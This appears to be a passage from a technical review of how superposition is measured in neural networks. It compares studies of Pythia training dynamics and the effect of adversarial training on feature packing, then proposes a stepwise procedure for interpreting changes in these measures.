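Comparing layers by their SAE counts can mislead even when the SAEs are trained with identical settings. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes SAEs with 32,768 latents for layers 8, 12 and 16 of Pythia-410M, trained with the same penalty on 300 million tokens. About 7,400 latents were active at once at layer 8, compared with about 250 at each of the two deeper layers. Reconstruction loss was also about a hundred times lower at layer 8. The paper concludes that all three layers hold more features than their 1,024 dimensions. But the layer 8 SAE had seven times as many active latents as the layer has dimensions, so the penalty hardly enforced sparsity there. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that its latents are features. A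 difference in activation scale could explain much of the gap between layer 8 and the deeper layers.

Comparisons between models depend on the choice of denominator. Song and colleagues measured eight trained models with widths from 1,536 to 5,120. In the deeper half of their layers, all eight had participation ratios near 117. The ratios varied much more among untrained networks of the same designs. If the narrowest and widest trained models had the same F, dividing by width would give the narrowest a score 3.3 times as high, while dividing by the participation ratio would give nearly equal scores.

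Overlap also depends much more on width than on the number of features. *SynthSAEBench* measures overlap by taking each feature's largest cosine similarity with any other feature and averaging over all features. For 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, this average is about 0.15, which the paper compares to the overlap among a billion features in about 2,000 dimensions. The 2,000-dimensional space would hold over 20,000 times as many features per dimension with similar overlap. Two models with equal overlap may therefore store very different numbers of features.

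### What the Pythia timelines have in common

Nobody seems to have published all four of overlap, effective rank, neuron scores and effective features for the same training run. Ge and colleagues come closest, because their crosscoders give the strength, direction and total dimensionality of features in one run. Bereska and colleagues plotted F beside the local learning coefficient, but only for a small network learning modular addition. Li and colleagues computed both effective rank and the decay exponent α from the same eigenvalues, so agreement between the two curves is not independent evidence.

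It is easy to misinterpret several measures together. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) examines a finished model that uses Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. It reports a mean interference score of 0.58 and an effective dimensionality of 0.189, presumably as a fraction of the width, and treats the low dimensionality as support for superposition. This doesn't follow, because a layer that stores only two perpendicular features in 100 dimensions also has a low effective dimensionality, but no superposition.

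For Pythia, the best available comparison is between studies that each used one or two measures:

| Study | Models and layers | Early training | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 160M to 12B, mainly the last layer | Effective rank collapses during warm-up | It rises, then falls |
| Song and colleagues | 1.4B, deeper half | Layers leave the region of trained models by step 256 and mostly return by 512 | Participation ratio falls late |
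| Ge and colleagues | 160M layer 6 and 6.9B layer 16 | Initial features dip near step 128, and new ones form from about 1,000 | Most new features last |
| Stecher and colleagues | 160M and 410M, four layers each | Fast turnover between steps 0 and 1,000 | Slower turnover, with a late collapse in the last layer of 160M |
| He and colleagues | Unembedding matrices of three models | Main change from step 512 to about 1,600 | Slower change |

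All five methods show a major reorganisation within roughly the first 1,600 steps, about 1% of training. Their agreement is useful because they fail in different ways. For example, a poor SAE can't affect Song and colleagues' participation ratio, and massive activations in the residual stream don't directly affect the cosines between unembedding rows.

These five results are not independent evidence of a general law, because all Pythia models saw the same text in the same order and their learning rate rose during a warm-up that ended at step 1,430. Any measure sensitive to the size of the updates could change at about that time, even if superposition did not. Training two small models with warm-ups of different lengths would test this. If the turning point moved with the end of warm-up, then its position near step 1,000 would be due to Pythia's training settings.

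The order of events within those 1,600 steps is also unknown. The dip in initial features near step 128 can't safely be linked to the collapse in effective rank, because the two measurements come from different layers, different text and, for Song and colleagues, a different model. Stecher and colleagues have no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so their data can't help determine the order. Even in Pythia-160M, which four of the five studies cover, the main analyses by Ge and colleagues and by Stecher and colleagues have no layer in common.

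When features appear depends on the layer. Ge and colleagues also trained smaller crosscoders on all twelve layers of Pythia-160M. In most middle layers, features developed as they did in layer 6, but in layers 0 and 1 most features were present from initialisation. A study of only the first two layers could therefore miss almost all of the emergence near step 1,000.

The two SAE studies also differ on how much of the initial structure survives. Ge and colleagues found that the initial features mostly fade. Stecher and colleagues found that about a third of the latents that later proved long-lived were already weakly active at step 0. These findings are compatible because a latent could keep responding to the same tokens, which Stecher and colleagues count as a match, while its decoder norm, which Ge and colleagues tracked, shrank. The number of features that survived will remain unknown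 until someone applies both measures to the same layer.

Even fewer results can be compared later in training. The late fall in effective rank that Li and colleagues found could be related to the loss of nearly all live latents in the last layer of Pythia-160M, but the first result comes from the last tokens of web passages and the second from tokens throughout documents in the Pile. Computing the effective rank of that layer at steps 80,000 and 120,000 on Stecher and colleagues' tokens would test the connection and would take little compute.

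### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered slightly to make it fail. Elhage and colleagues suggested that interference might make networks vulnerable to such inputs, and listed adversarial training as one promising way to control superposition. Two later studies reached different conclusions about its effect.

In image classifiers trained by Bereska and colleagues, F rose to as much as twice its value under ordinary training when there were two classes, and fell by up to 60% when there were ten. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper image network, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the deepest gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues propose that networks with spare capacity add defensive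 features, while networks with little capacity have to drop features.

Elimadi found only reductions. In toy networks, adversarial training lowered ‖W‖²_F/m and increased the number of dropped features at all four sparsity levels tested (0.78 to 0.90). This reproduced a result by Gorton and Lewis (2025). In the second experiment, with 30 strong and 70 weak features, the adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the weak ones at every sparsity level.

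The two studies used different measures, but that alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. When Bereska and colleagues computed both measures from the weights of toy networks, each had a correlation of 0.99 with the reference values. But those networks had ordinary training, and adversarial training might also shrink the weights. If every column of W became 10% shorter, ‖W‖²_F/m would fall by 19% with no change in the number of features or their angles. Elimadi's count of dropped features is better evidence because it includes a feature only when its column becomes shorter than 0.01.

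The settings differ more. Elimadi's network reconstructs a fixed list of 100 features, so adversarial training can't add defensive ones. In the second experiment, ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels, so adversarial training couldn't raise the number there. A classifier has no fixed list, so training can add new features to its hidden layer. The toy networks also had five features per dimension, similar to the low-capacity case where Bereska and colleagues found reductions too.

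The experiment's setup helps explain the match with the 70 weak features. Elimadi multiplied strong features by 6 and weak ones by 0.2. Squared errors on weak features therefore count about 900 times less, so dropping those features raises the loss only slightly. The attack's size was a tenth of the average input length, or about 0.9 at the highest sparsity. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attack can be larger than the feature itself.

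Bereska and colleagues' results also have weaknesses. They used the same SAE penalty for every network, so F could change if adversarial training altered the scale of the activations. The evidence was clearer for convolutional networks (p < 0.02) than for MLPs (p ≈ 0.09). They also report changes relative to ordinary training, so a doubling of F could be a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 per neuron, which is still below their threshold for superposition.

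The studies are therefore compatible, but they don't establish when robustness increases or reduces the packing degree. A direct comparison would normalise the activations, then compute F, ‖W‖²_F/m and a recovery score on the same toy networks. It would also need toy networks with more dimensions than features, where the capacity explanation predicts a smaller reduction.

### A decision procedure

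Suppose a measure has risen or fallen between two checkpoints. The following checks eliminate the most common alternatives before anyone attributes the change to superposition:

1. **Scale.** Normalise the activations, set aside any dominant direction, and repeat the measurement. If the change disappears, it came from activation scale or the dominant direction.
2. **Frequency and strength.** Match latents between the checkpoints. Rebuild the later covariance matrix from the later directions, but with the variances and correlations that the latents had at the earlier checkpoint. If effective rank returns to its earlier value, the directions did not cause the change. For F, leave out the few latents whose shares changed most and recompute it at both checkpoints. In the pentagon, the first check restores an effective rank of 2, and the second gives F = 4 both times.
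3. **Reconstruction error.** Compare SAE measures at equal explained variance, as well as at fixed settings.
4. **Seed noise.** Compare the change with the spread between SAE seeds. If three seeds give F values of 980, 1,000 and 1,020 at one checkpoint and 1,000, 1,020 and 1,040 at the next, the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors.
5. **Geometry.** Compare D_i for each feature, or the tail of large cosines, with random directions of the same number and lengths.
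6. **Recovery.** Count how many features on a fixed list a decoder can read to a fixed tolerance, and repeat the count at both checkpoints.

In toy models, the geometric test also needs Bal's control for under-training.

The recovery test is the hardest to carry out in a language model. A packing degree above 1 requires more than m recovered features, which means at least 769 in Pythia-160M, so probes for 200 labelled concepts are too few, however accurate they are. An experimenter could instead choose 2,000 common words and test whether a decoder can tell from one activation vector which of them occurred in the previous 20 tokens. The labels come directly from the text, and the features are sparse because most of the words are absent from most passages.

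Word occurrence is only one kind of feature, and a decoder may infer some words from others. Fitting the decoder on one set of documents and scoring it on another prevents memorisation but does not remove the correlations between words. It helps to measure how well the other words in the passage predict each word, and to report the words for which the activations add little to that prediction. The count should also be repeated at step 0, because even an untrained network passes forward some information about earlier tokens.

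Fitting both a linear decoder and one with a ReLU is useful because the two gave different results for the pentagon. If only the linear decoder's count changes, the features may have become harder to read linearly without disappearing from the layer.

The geometric and recovery results then have to be read together:

| Overlap relative to random directions | Readable features per dimension | Interpretation |
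|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise, to a value above 1 | More superposition |
| Rises | No change | More overlap among the same features, perhaps because they are correlated |
| Rises | Fall | More interference, with fewer usable features |
| No change | Rise | New features, but no geometric evidence of tighter packing |
| Falls | Fall, from a value above 1 | Less superposition |

The interpretation applies only to the tested features and layer. If the two results disagree, it is better to describe the change by what was measured, such as "effective rank fell" or "F rose", than to call it a change in superposition. If they agree, repeating both tests on a second training run shows whether the change is specific to the first run.
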